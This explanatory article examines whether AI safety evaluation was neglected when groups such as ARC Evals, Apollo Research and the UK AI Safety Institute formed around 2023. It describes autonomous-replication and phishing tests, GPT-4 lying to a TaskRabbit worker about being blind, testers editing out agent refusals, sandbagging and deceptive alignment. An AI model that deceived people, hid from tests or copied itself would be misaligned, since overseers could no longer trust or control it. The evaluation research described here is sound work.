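# Was AI Safety Evaluation Neglected When New Organizations Formed in 2023?

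## Evaluation work and the organizations founded around 2023

AI safety evaluation is the practice of testing AI models to judge what risks they pose. In an evaluation, or "eval", a researcher gives a model a task or puts it in a situation, records what it does, and draws a conclusion about what it can do or tends to do. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, evaluate their own models, while third-party evaluators test models that others built. Few third-party evaluators existed in 2022. Over the next year several nonprofits and a British government institute took up the work, and more organizations have joined since. Researchers and funders disagree about whether these newcomers filled a real gap, and about how long new organizations could still add much.

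### What an evaluation tests

The UK government defined evaluations broadly when it set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes them as thorough assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties". These include abilities that would help someone misuse the model, for instance in a cyberattack; abilities that could worsen social harms, such as persuasion; the strength of the system's safeguards; and "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to humans losing control of it. The government acknowledged that an evaluation may not find the limits of what a model can do, and said the institute would not use its tests to declare any system safe.

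A model's abilities and tendencies need different tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a weapon or copy itself to new servers. A propensity evaluation tests whether a model tends to behave badly, such as by deceiving its users, when it could do otherwise.

Suppose a model looks after a small company's server, where a log records every command. In a capability test, a researcher tells the model to erase all trace of its last session and counts how often it succeeds. In a propensity test, the researcher asks the model to tidy up a database, without mentioning the log, and arranges the task so that tidying destroys some customer records and the log shows who did it. The researcher then counts how often the model alters the log. If a model erases its traces in 19 of 20 attempts when told to, but never touches the log in 200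 runs of the tidying job, it has a dangerous skill that would be useful to anyone who steals or misuses it, but it has shown no inclination to use that skill unprompted. If another model succeeds in only 2 of 20 attempts but alters the log in 40 of the 200 runs, it has shown the inclination but has little skill, and the next version may have more.

ARC Evals, the Californian team that began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022, published an outline of its procedure. The model repeatedly proposed actions, such as running some code on a remote server, and staff carried out each one and returned the result. If an action could do real harm, they simulated the outcome. For example, when the model tried to send an email, a researcher received it and replied according to the experiment's instructions. When the model got stuck, staff adjusted the prompt to see whether a small change would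 get it through. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly, so a failure means little unless the tester tried hard to help it succeed. ARC Evals admitted that its tests were not yet robust, partly because it had not fine-tuned the models (trained them further to fix particular weaknesses).

Help of that kind would spoil a propensity test, which is meant to show what a model does when left to choose. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* (2024), from an AI Safety Camp project, describes such tests as measuring which kinds of behavior a model prioritizes over others. The tester therefore has to give the model a real choice, and the model may recognize the situation as a test. Mckernon's *Improving the safety of AI evals* (2023) points out that a test can end up selecting for deception, because a badly behaved but honest model fails while a badly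 behaved and deceptive one passes. Capability tests have a milder version of this problem, since a model could underperform on purpose.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

People who call a field neglected may mean that few people work in it, or that few do relative to its importance. They may also mean that nobody else would have done the work soon, so whoever does it deserves all the credit. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

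Suppose hospitals start using a new type of battery in their ventilators, and only two engineers in the country test it for fire risk. The work is plainly neglected by headcount, but whether two engineers are too few depends on how many batteries hospitals use. If hospitals own forty, two engineers can check them all in a week, so the field has all the people it needs despite being tiny. If hospitals own half a million, two engineers are far too few.

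Now suppose there are half a million batteries, and parliament has passed a law requiring a national laboratory with sixty staff to take over the testing in six months. The testing effort is still too small for its importance, but somebody else is about to do the work. A third engineer who starts today and checks 100 batteries a month would complete 600 checks that the laboratory would otherwise have done a little later. That could matter a great deal if a fire is likely this winter, but it could also matter very little.

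Whether AI safety evaluation looks neglected also depends on how the field is defined. "Evaluation" can include every benchmark, even of a chatbot's grammar, or only tests for catastrophic abilities. The broad definition can make the field look crowded even when few people are testing for these abilities.

Each meaning of "neglected" needs its own evidence. Counting staff shows whether a field is small. Deciding whether it is too small requires judging the marginal contribution, meaning what one more person or organization would add to the existing work. The claim that nobody else was coming is the hardest to check because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence is what other people were planning and funding at the time. The useful question for a founder or funder is whether the field receives less work than its value justifies, so that one more person or group would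 add a lot. They can then check their answer against other people's plans.

### The foundings, 2022 to 2026

The organizations below are listed in the order they appeared. Several later changed their purpose, and one originally had little to do with testing.

- In 2022 Beth Barnes and a small team started ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They set out to test for "autonomous replication": whether a model could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team, which now goes by the name METR, counts 2023 as its first full year of operation.
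- On April 24, 2023, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers announced start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a body they had first made public in March. Its main business was to build up national capability and get public services using the technology. Ministers promised work on safety and reliability, but no program of testing for dangerous abilities.
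- On May 29, 2023, Apollo Research (2023) announced its existence in London. It set out to test for deception, meaning a model that seems to share its developers' aims while hiding that it does not. It planned to combine tests of behavior with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.
- On September 7, 2023, the British taskforce took a new name and a new job. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) would build a research team inside government to evaluate risks from the most advanced models, with cyberattacks and biological threats as its leading examples.
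- On November 2, 2023, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body. The prime minister had announced the change a week earlier, on October 26, as Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's task was to test new models before and after release, for risks from bias and misinformation up to a complete loss of control. It now has the name AI Security Institute.
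- On December 4, 2023, ARC Evals left ARC and became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in its own right. It had announced the plan on September 19. Its subject stayed the same: twelve days after the change of name it was offering a bounty for tasks to measure autonomous agents, which are models that carry out long jobs by themselves.
- Also in 2023, Palisade Research started work under Jeffrey Ladish, who had earlier helped build Anthropic's information security team. It set out to study what present-day models can do as attackers, in order to understand the risk of losing control of later ones, as Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, explained. In Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research General Support*, a notice of a $1.68 million grant, the funder listed hacking, deception and persuasion as its subjects.
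- In October 2024, by the date in SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a conference biography, Steinhardt and a co-founder launched Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In *Introducing Transluce*, the founders proposed to build open tools, with AI agents doing much of the labor, that any outside evaluator could use to examine a model's behavior and internals.
- In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services, as an outside evaluator. In Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, the company offered developers a way to have models tested before release, and governments a way to avoid building a testing service of their own.
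- On January 15, 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) opened to the public, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported. Its founder, Miles Brundage, wants outside auditors to check developers' safety claims. AVERI itself works mostly on standards and pilot projects; according to Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly".

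Testing a model before release requires a developer's cooperation as well as staff, so an organization may be founded well before it runs its first pre-deployment test. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their systems before release by September 2023. Apollo Research announced itself with starter funding and planned to hire once it had raised more. Its *About Apollo* dates its pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 to 2024. The AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing almost eight months after the taskforce started, which means early 2024. Outside testing of unreleased models therefore remained limited until 2024, even though many organizations were announced in 2023.

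The division of labor has also shifted. ARC Evals started with capabilities and Apollo Research with deception, so their work looked complementary. METR now also studies whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions, which is close to Apollo's original focus. Apollo has become more commercial. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and was setting up a team to build products for monitoring AI agents. Overlap between two evaluators in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that they overlapped when they began.

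### Two disputes

One dispute is whether there was a gap in evaluation work at the start, in 2022 and 2023. The UK government thought so in November 2023, writing that only a small number of private organizations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work happened inside AI companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. It also saw evaluation work spreading in universities. Whether there was a gap depends largely on whether a developer's tests of its own model can substitute for an outsider's. If they can, the field already had capable suppliers, since Mckernon's list of prominent organizations working on evaluations in 2023 included OpenAI and Anthropic as well as ARC Evals. Otherwise, the companies' own tests left the gap open, however good they were.

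The answer also depends on what governments would have done without the nonprofits. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a late-2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, lists the United States and Singapore alongside Britain as countries with new national bodies for testing AI. That three governments acted within months of each other suggests that outside testing was coming anyway. But the British effort was not independent of the nonprofits. The taskforce put Paul Christiano, ARC's co-founder, on its advisory board and made ARC Evals one of its first partners. ARC Evals may well have sped up the government program that a skeptic would say could have replaced it. If so, the program's quick arrival is weaker evidence against the nonprofit's value than it seems.

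The other dispute is about when new entrants, meaning organizations that start evaluation work after others are already doing it, stopped adding much. By January 2026 Brundage was describing many nonprofits and companies "cropping up", with projects starting and stopping all the time, but the number of organizations does not show that the work is getting done. In a call for more research, Open Philanthropy argued that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play, which is a reason to want more evaluators. It also warned that third-party evaluators already faced significant limits on access, meaning the model, internals, records, staff and time that a developer lets an outside tester use. That is a reason to doubt what another evaluator could do, because a new organization without access would have to wait behind the existing ones. Both can be true for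 different kinds of work. Anyone can run a new test on a public model, so the main limits on that work are good ideas and skilled people. Tests on unreleased models depend on a few companies' consent, and entrants may have stopped adding much to those tests years before they stopped adding to the rest.

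## The case that the testing was neglected

The case for a gap begins with how small ARC Evals was. Beth Barnes left OpenAI for ARC in the summer of 2022. She told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that her evaluation work there began with conversations with Paul Christiano about what a good AI company should do. That July, *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022) advertised for 3 to 10 contractors to join the three or four contractors and interns she already had. She offered $50 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, thought the work would probably last two months or more, and expected to hire one to three people in the following months. She was still looking for contractors on September 9, more than seven weeks later.

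Ten recruits working the minimum hours would have added the equivalent of five full-time staff, so the project would have stayed tiny even if the advertisement had fully succeeded. Early in 2023 Barnes told an audience that ARC Evals had received few applications, perhaps because it had kept a low profile, and that suitable people had assumed the team already had enough candidates. This slow recruitment is harder to interpret, because it shows that the team was short of staff but not how many people other groups employed.

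### Testing whether a model could copy itself

The contractors and the model played a kind of text-based game, with the model as the player and the contractors as the outside world. The model tried to gain money and copy itself, while the contractors wrote what happened next, suggested better actions and explained why the model's own ideas were good or bad. The contractors also argued among themselves. Some looked for a step that any successful attempt to seize power would need and that current models could not manage with any prompt. Others tried to find a way around that step, or to show that the model could complete it with a better prompt, some fine-tuning or a helper program.

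By early 2023 the team's stated threshold was autonomous replication while avoiding shutdown, even if the model needed fine-tuning first. Barnes chose it because many of the disasters she could imagine included a stage in which copies of a model spread and became hard to switch off. Someone might steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a company with millions of customers might not notice one agent running through its service. She also expected a model to reach this threshold before it could rapidly improve its own design, since it would first need to edit a short program without breaking itself.

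A language model only produces text, so the team wrote a small program, known as scaffolding, to turn that text into actions. The program gave the model three commands. One ran code on a server, and another started a fresh copy of the model with a task of its own. The third did nothing except let the model write out its reasoning. The staff then tried the model on pieces of the larger job:

- improving the scaffolding code itself;
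- writing a convincing phishing message or building a fake website;
- renting a server, copying the program onto it, starting a language model there and connecting the two;
- getting a person to do something the model could not do, such as a physical errand.

Barnes showed how this went with text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models. A model can take in only a limited length of text at once, and the task was to add a reminder to the model's own prompt of how much room it had left. The first copy of the model sensibly asked a second copy to find where the code already dealt with that limit. The second copy searched the file and saved the results as notes, but the search had found nothing, so the notes were blank. It then opened the notes to check them, reported that it had found some matches, and sent the first copy a summary of code that did not exist.

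Fine-tuning might have fixed that mistake, but Barnes doubted that it would be enough for the model to succeed. The model confused the server, the weights and the program with one another, lost track of what it was doing in long tasks, and quite often shut itself down by deleting every file on the server. She still took the result seriously, because a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a model could copy itself, and now she could identify the step at which it failed.

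These tests relied heavily on people, who simulated the results of risky actions and judged whether the model had completed some of the tasks. Sometimes they fixed a mistake and let the model continue, to see whether it then succeeded or ran into several new problems, which gave a rough idea of how far it was from being dangerous. Barnes conceded that all this made the tests expensive and subjective. The subjectivity bothered her more, because a company could hardly accept a verdict that depended on whether the auditor liked it.

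Barnes argued that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model should spend at least a few percent of that on checking whether it is catastrophically dangerous. Three percent of $200 million is $6 million, while ten contractors on the terms she had advertised would have cost about half a million dollars a year. This comparison supports the claim of neglect better than the headcount does, because it sets the effort against what was at stake. But it assumes that the checks would change what companies do. Barnes thought they could, because a company might build a dangerous model if it wrongly believed the model was safe or feared that a competitor would go first, and a test that everyone had accepted in advance would help in both cases. She hoped this might delay a disaster by something like a year. In early 2023 that was a guess, since her team was still working out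 what to measure.

### What the GPT-4 and Claude tests found

OpenAI approached ARC while recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 before release, and Anthropic gave ARC early access to its model Claude. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC gave early versions of GPT-4 a scaffolding program, a small amount of money and an account with a language model service. It then tested the model on tasks that included phishing a particular person, hiding its traces on a server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found the model "ineffective" at replicating.

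The model had more help than that summary suggests. Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* in June 2023 that it had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed its typed instructions. Staff sometimes had the model produce several options and chose the most promising one, or corrected things it had made up. They were trying to estimate what a fine-tuned version could do, because they could not fine-tune it themselves.

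ARC had not tested the final version of GPT-4, which could handle longer text and was better at solving problems than earlier versions. Weaknesses in both areas had helped hold those versions back. OpenAI acknowledged this and wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgment. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, before that work was done. OpenAI's own account is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that the testing fell short of what was needed.

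ARC Evals later published a fuller account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. In those 48 runs, the agents completed the task nine times and partly completed it three times. All nine successes came on four simple tasks: finding a password in a set of files, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC stories and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent managed to set up a Bitcoin wallet, install a language model on a rented server or carry out a phishing attack.

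In the longest run that the researchers describe, they asked an agent to obtain the Harvard login of a student who had agreed to take part. The agent left the student's connection with Harvard out of its subtasks, so it researched a different person with the same name. It wrote a personalized invitation to a university event and built an unconvincing login page, then got stuck on a web-hosting site, repeatedly clicking the wrong part of the page. In another task, the Claude agent had to make sure that its own program would restart after a crash. It tested its solution with a command that would have permanently shut down that program if the researchers had not set up a harmless stand-in.

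Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to survive and spread on their own, but they would not say the same of the next generation of models unless someone tested those models during training. They also found that the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version ARC had examined, although its agent could handle longer text. The pre-release tests therefore probably understated the abilities of the model the public received.

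More evaluators would have helped with only some of the limits of these tests. They could have run each task several times instead of once per agent, or built a working browser sooner, but only OpenAI could have provided the final model or permission to fine-tune it. Some evidence also suggests that the small team judged GPT-4 fairly well. Barnes told Filan that the team had forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than her staff had. The public's discoveries came in at the low end of the forecast. A much larger team testing GPT-4 in the same way might not have learned much more about it.

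Others did go on to test whether AI systems could replicate themselves. OpenAI was running its own replication tests by 2024, and its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps. OpenAI also gave the model machine learning tasks that METR had written, and it failed all ten attempts. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) still used ARC Evals' list of abilities as a point of comparison, although its own test was stricter in one respect, since the system had to copy its own weights to another machine and run there. These later tests are good evidence that ARC Evals had asked a useful question early, but they cannot show how long others would have taken to ask it.

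### Barnes's map of the field

ARC Evals was small, but other groups were also working on evaluations. In early 2023 Barnes sorted their work by how much labor it took and by its purpose. Some groups were building benchmarks that a computer could run and score automatically within minutes, while others had researchers probe a model by hand for months. Some researchers studied early signs of dangerous abilities that future models might have, while others tried to judge directly whether a current model, or one they expected soon, was dangerous.

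She thought the two tended to go together. Most others in the field worked on cheap tests of early signs, such as measuring how a score changed as models grew larger, while her team did expensive work aimed at a direct judgment. She named dangers her team lacked the capacity to cover, such as a model with narrow scientific skill that could help someone build a biological weapon, or a chatbot that nudged millions of users in one direction. She said other people were thinking about those dangers, but she wanted more people working on them.

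Barnes argued that in 2023 hardly anyone was making a direct, expensive judgment of whether a particular model was dangerous, though she readily said that others were doing good work in AI safety evaluation more broadly.

Whether that gap mattered depends on whether cheap benchmarks could do the same job. Barnes gave Filan several reasons to think they could not. People who build a benchmark tend to pick questions they can collect and mark quickly, and those are often the questions models learn to answer first. A medical exam is a reasonable guide to how good a doctor someone will be, but a much worse guide to what a model can do. GPT-4, for example, could list the steps of a phishing campaign in some detail, so it would have done well on a written test. But it described them the way an article warning potential victims might, and when it attempted one, it would send the email before building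 the website it linked to.

She also doubted that universities or AI companies would fill the gap unprompted. Building good tests requires organizing people and checking for dull mistakes, and researchers can get a reasonable share of the academic credit for publishing something careless. She had also seen little sign that companies had excellent private benchmarks. ARC Evals argued that, however good the companies' tests were, the decision to build or release a model that might cause a global catastrophe "can't lie only with the company that creates it".

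There are reasons to discount Barnes's map. She was recruiting when she drew it, and she gave her impression of the field without counting anyone. People may also have had good reason to avoid this kind of work, which she herself had called costly and subjective. Hands-on probing was also a little less rare than the map implies. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in outside specialists in chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and other subjects, and some of them tried to get dangerous help out of the model. But they looked mostly at what a person could do with GPT-4. Of the experts whose work OpenAI described, only ARC asked what the model might manage by itself.

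ARC was not providing outside oversight, either. It had worked under confidentiality agreements and could publish only what the companies allowed. Barnes told Filan that she regarded the tests as research collaborations and that her team had "no power to tell them what to do". In the middle of 2024, two years after she had begun this work, she knew of no organization that had both guaranteed access to companies' models and the freedom to report what it found. Founding a new nonprofit would not have been enough to secure both.

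### Propensity testing

None of ARC Evals' tests measured what a model tends to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, and in the phishing run the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Each time, the staff overrode the refusal by editing the agent's text. For instance, they replaced a sentence saying that it could not complete the task with one saying that it would make a plan, then let it continue. This was usually enough to stop it from refusing again. Kinniment and colleagues did this on purpose, because they were testing what the agent was able to do.

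Barnes explained the choice in 2023. Alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend, "isn't currently good enough to be a significant factor keeping models safe". She argued that the models were safe because they were not capable enough to do much harm, so capability was the thing to check. Good behavior throughout testing would not have reassured her much, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that the public will try, and the model may recognize the test.

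The best-known episode from the GPT-4 tests illustrates how little anyone was measuring models' tendencies at the time. The model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When ARC's staff prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This shows that GPT-4 could lie to get a job done, but not whether it was inclined to, because ARC was not counting how often it lied.

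In 2023, the best-known team in the area had put off propensity testing, which suggests that few people were doing it. But if Barnes was right, a propensity test would have revealed little about whether that year's models were safe to release, so the work was not neglected in the sense that matters to a founder. The case for starting then has to rest on the future, because Barnes's reasoning held only while models were weak, and good tests take time to develop. She already had ideas for one in 2023. Researchers would train a model to be deceptive in its hidden reasoning while appearing friendly in its visible reasoning, then give it to a company that could see and train only the visible part. If the hidden reasoning was still deceptive afterward, nobody should trust the company's training methods.

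In 2025 Barnes said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that deliberate underperformance was harder to rule out in models that do long, hidden reasoning. She did not think the models of the time were very likely to be doing this, but a capability test would give the same result whether a model was weak or pretending to be. Capability testing therefore depends on knowing something about a model's tendencies, and can no longer be kept separate from propensity testing. By October 2025 METR was reviewing Anthropic's own reports on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anyone who had begun building propensity tests in 2023 had about two years' head start, which is a fair argument that more people should have been working on them.

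### Apollo Research

Apollo Research focused on deception from the beginning. Its mid-2023 request for donations on the website Manifund, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, described deceptive alignment as a topic that had received little empirical research "until very recently and is still neglected". That was the founders' own view, but some donors shared it. Evan Hubinger, who contributed $100,000, wrote that his ideal plan for a new organization would look much like Apollo's, and pointed to earlier essays on monitoring models for deception. The idea was therefore already in circulation, but it had lacked a team working on it full-time.

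Apollo Research announced eight starting members, but one soon left, another ran operations, and a third was not due to join for some months. Its request on Manifund listed six technical staff. They divided their effort between behavioral tests and interpretability, which the founders thought was not yet ready to use on the most advanced models. Probably well under six people were building deception tests at Apollo in the summer of 2023.

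Apollo's plan also started closer to capability testing than the word "deception" might suggest. When a reader asked whether Apollo would test if a model could deceive or if it was inclined to, the answer was both. Apollo would first check whether a model, given plenty of help, had the separate skills that deception requires, and then test more general deception. Next it would gradually withdraw the help to see whether the model still deceived. It would study which training methods make a model more likely to deceive only after that. Apollo was filling a gap that ARC Evals had left, but its first tests resembled the kind ARC Evals already ran, applied to a different ability.

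Apollo raised money quickly. At the end of May 2023, it estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*, a grant notice dated June 2023, records $1,535,480 for startup costs, more than that shortfall. Apollo soon reported about $500,000 more from SFF, another funder of AI safety work, and less than $200,000 from everyone else.

This weakens the case that evaluation lacked money. If large funders will cover a new group's first year within weeks, they do not need persuading that the work matters, and a small donor who arrives later adds less than the original appeal implied. But the grant does less to weaken the case that evaluation lacked founders. It paid for a team that already existed, and funders cannot give a startup grant until somebody has started something, so it is poor evidence that the same work would have happened without that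 team.

Even the evidence on funding was mixed. Apollo said it had enough money to keep its existing staff for about a year but not to expand, and it asked for roughly $600,000 to hire three more people. Hubinger and another donor, Tristan Hume, together gave $300,000. Apollo also reported that several funders had held back or given less because the project was popular and they expected someone else to pay. A widely admired project can therefore be short of money while outsiders who hear only the praise assume it is fully funded.

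How far Apollo was short of money depends on whose estimate one accepts. Apollo thought it could spend $5 million to $7 million well in its first year, several times what it had raised, and noted that Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had started with $10 million. Hubinger worried that Apollo might be growing too fast. Marcus Abramovitch, an enthusiastic donor, observed that any organization will want to raise as much as it can, which may be more than is best for the field. He did not know the right figure, and a group's own estimate of its needs is not enough to determine it.

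Apollo responded to the worry about speed by saying that time was short and that it could always pause hiring later. It also told donors that there would soon be "lots of evals organizations popping up that don't care about catastrophic risk". Its founders expected the evaluation field to grow soon, but thought the part they cared about would stay small unless groups like theirs grew too.

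## The case that the gap was narrow or about to be filled

A skeptic could use Apollo's forecast to argue that the gap was about to be filled. If many evaluation groups were going to appear anyway, a founder in 2023 was doing slightly earlier what others would soon have done. The skeptic could also argue that researchers were testing language models on a large scale well before 2023, and that the field lacked trustworthy tests rather than people to run them. These three claims need separate evidence, since each could be true even if the others are false.

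### Testing that already existed

By 2022 the evaluation of language models was a busy research field, though most of it had nothing to do with danger. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks released that year, mostly scored models on how often they gave the right answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a Stanford project by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 42 kinds of task. On 16 core tasks it tried to measure accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Earlier researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of those core tasks, and HELM raised the figure to 96%. The paper has fifty authors, whereas Barnes was advertising that year for at most ten contractors.

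HELM included extra tests on particular subjects, such as reasoning, copyright and disinformation, but otherwise measured general skill and everyday harms. Its method also made it a poor test of dangerous capabilities. To compare models fairly, Liang and colleagues gave them all the same simple prompts, and they acknowledged that more elaborate prompting would get better results. They found that one model's accuracy on one task could range from 30% to 80% depending on the details of the prompt. That variation may be acceptable when ranking models, but showing that a model cannot do something dangerous requires looking for the prompts that get the best results.

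Two AI companies were also red teaming their models, which means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had one model write half a million opening questions for a chatbot, and used another program to pick out the offensive replies, of which there were 18,444, or 3.7%. When they rewarded the question-writing model for provoking the chatbot, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, mostly by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. They also looked for leaked training data, for real phone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own, and for groups of people it tended to insult. This was a propensity test for rudeness and carelessness with private information, but it did not cover whether the chatbot would deceive its developers.

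Anthropic used people instead. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers, who most often tried to get discrimination, hate speech or incitement to violence out of the models. Some asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine. The researchers acknowledged that judging the answers took knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and that they did not know whether their workers had it. No worker asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included some Python. The researchers suggested that outside organizations with specialist knowledge could do such tests. Anthropic was thus describing a gap in September 2022, when Barnes was still looking for contractors.

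Anthropic's work on "model-written evaluations", published that December, came closer to what Apollo later set out to do. Researchers had a language model write the test questions, some of which asked a chatbot whether it would object to being shut down. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a model saying it does not mind being shut down is no evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it.

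The skeptic's best evidence is OpenAI's work on GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, a few weeks after Barnes's first advertisement, and eventually engaged more than 50. Many of them ran real tests of dangerous abilities:

- Specialists in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. It also gave vague or wrong answers, especially to requests for several steps of instructions, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.
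- Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It wrote good phishing emails when someone supplied the background on the target.
- One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and a purchasing tool, then asked for a substitute for a leukemia drug. The system found one that was for sale, and the compound arrived at the tester's home.

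More staff at OpenAI would not have removed some of these tests' limits. The company chose the experts and the subjects, and acknowledged that its choices probably favored risks that academics and AI firms were already concerned about. The weapons specialists judged what the model could do but did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use it that way. OpenAI called the exercise useful but not comprehensive.

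Many people were therefore testing language models in 2022, and ARC Evals was not the only group testing them for dangerous abilities. By headcount, evaluation in the broad sense was not neglected, and dozens of people were testing for misuse. The remaining gap is narrower and consists of tests of what a model might do by itself, tests of whether it would deceive, and assessments by people the developer had not chosen. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that very few evaluations were aimed at extreme risks, by which they meant damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Paul Christiano of ARC was one of the 21 authors, so the paper is not entirely independent of Barnes's view. But 13 of the others worked at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and they were describing a shortage in their own companies' field.

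### Testing that was on its way

A real gap may not be worth filling if someone better equipped is about to fill it. This argument works only if companies and governments were going to start testing soon for reasons of their own, and if their tests could have replaced those of an independent group.

AI companies were certainly starting to work on safety evaluations. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, helped organize a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. By May DeepMind was testing whether its models could manipulate people. In one test, a game called "Make-me-say", the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word in conversation. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine kinds of dangerous ability and proposed that developers test for them before, during and after training, and delay or pause training if the results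 were bad enough. Their paper urged developers to invest in this work but did not commit any of them to it. In October 2023 OpenAI announced a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks from its models. Evaluations became a critical part of both OpenAI's preparedness framework and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, as *The limits of black-box evaluations* explains.

The British government had far more money than any nonprofit, and its £100 million was roughly eighty times the grant that got Apollo started. But in April 2023 it planned to spend that money on infrastructure for AI models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. When ministers appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce in June, the prime minister still talked about growth and better services. He also spoke of a duty to future generations to make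 sure AI developed safely, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The clear change came on September 7, when ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, as they told the UK Parliament. The Taskforce now argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". It also had a promise of deep access to models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which no nonprofit had.

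The timing matters because founders can act only on what they know at the time. In the summer of 2022, Barnes had no announced government program to wait for. When Apollo's founders went public at the end of May 2023, they could see that companies were taking up the subject, but the British plan announced by then was mainly for adopting AI. Anyone who founded an evaluation group after September 7 knew that a government with £100 million was entering the field.

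It is unclear whether the UK government would have turned to testing without the independent groups. In November 2023 it called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", and it would have known that AI was moving fast without ARC Evals, a small team in Berkeley. But the plan it announced in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, was not a testing plan, so the release explains why the government spent the money better than it explains what the money was spent on. Several things could have changed the plan between April and September, including Hogarth, and nobody can say how much of the change to credit to ARC Evals.

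Independent groups were the first to test models for self-replication. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude for it about a year before the AI Safety Institute began testing unreleased models. But ARC Evals was not the first to test for dangerous abilities in general, since OpenAI's weapons and cybersecurity experts were doing so at about the same time.

ARC Evals also influenced what others tested for. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous abilities includes "self-proliferation", which covers a model that earns money, buys computing power and uses it to run other AI systems. This is very close to the threshold Barnes described early in 2023, and the paper cites her team's tests as an example. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told officials to make developers of the most powerful models report certain red-team findings. The order's list of four dangers, as summarized in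 2024 by the AI governance research group Convergence Analysis, includes self-replication alongside biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and attempts to influence events. The idea was not new, since OpenAI traced it to a 1988 computer worm, and someone else might have applied it to language models. Still, ARC Evals was the group that had turned it into a test by the time officials were writing rules.

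The government body's staff had trained mainly at companies and older nonprofits, and little at the new groups. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported in September 2023 that it had recruited people who had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind, the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human Compatible AI, a university group. Leung joined that October and became its chief technology officer, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Geoffrey Irving, who had supervised DeepMind's red-teaming paper, later became its chief scientist.

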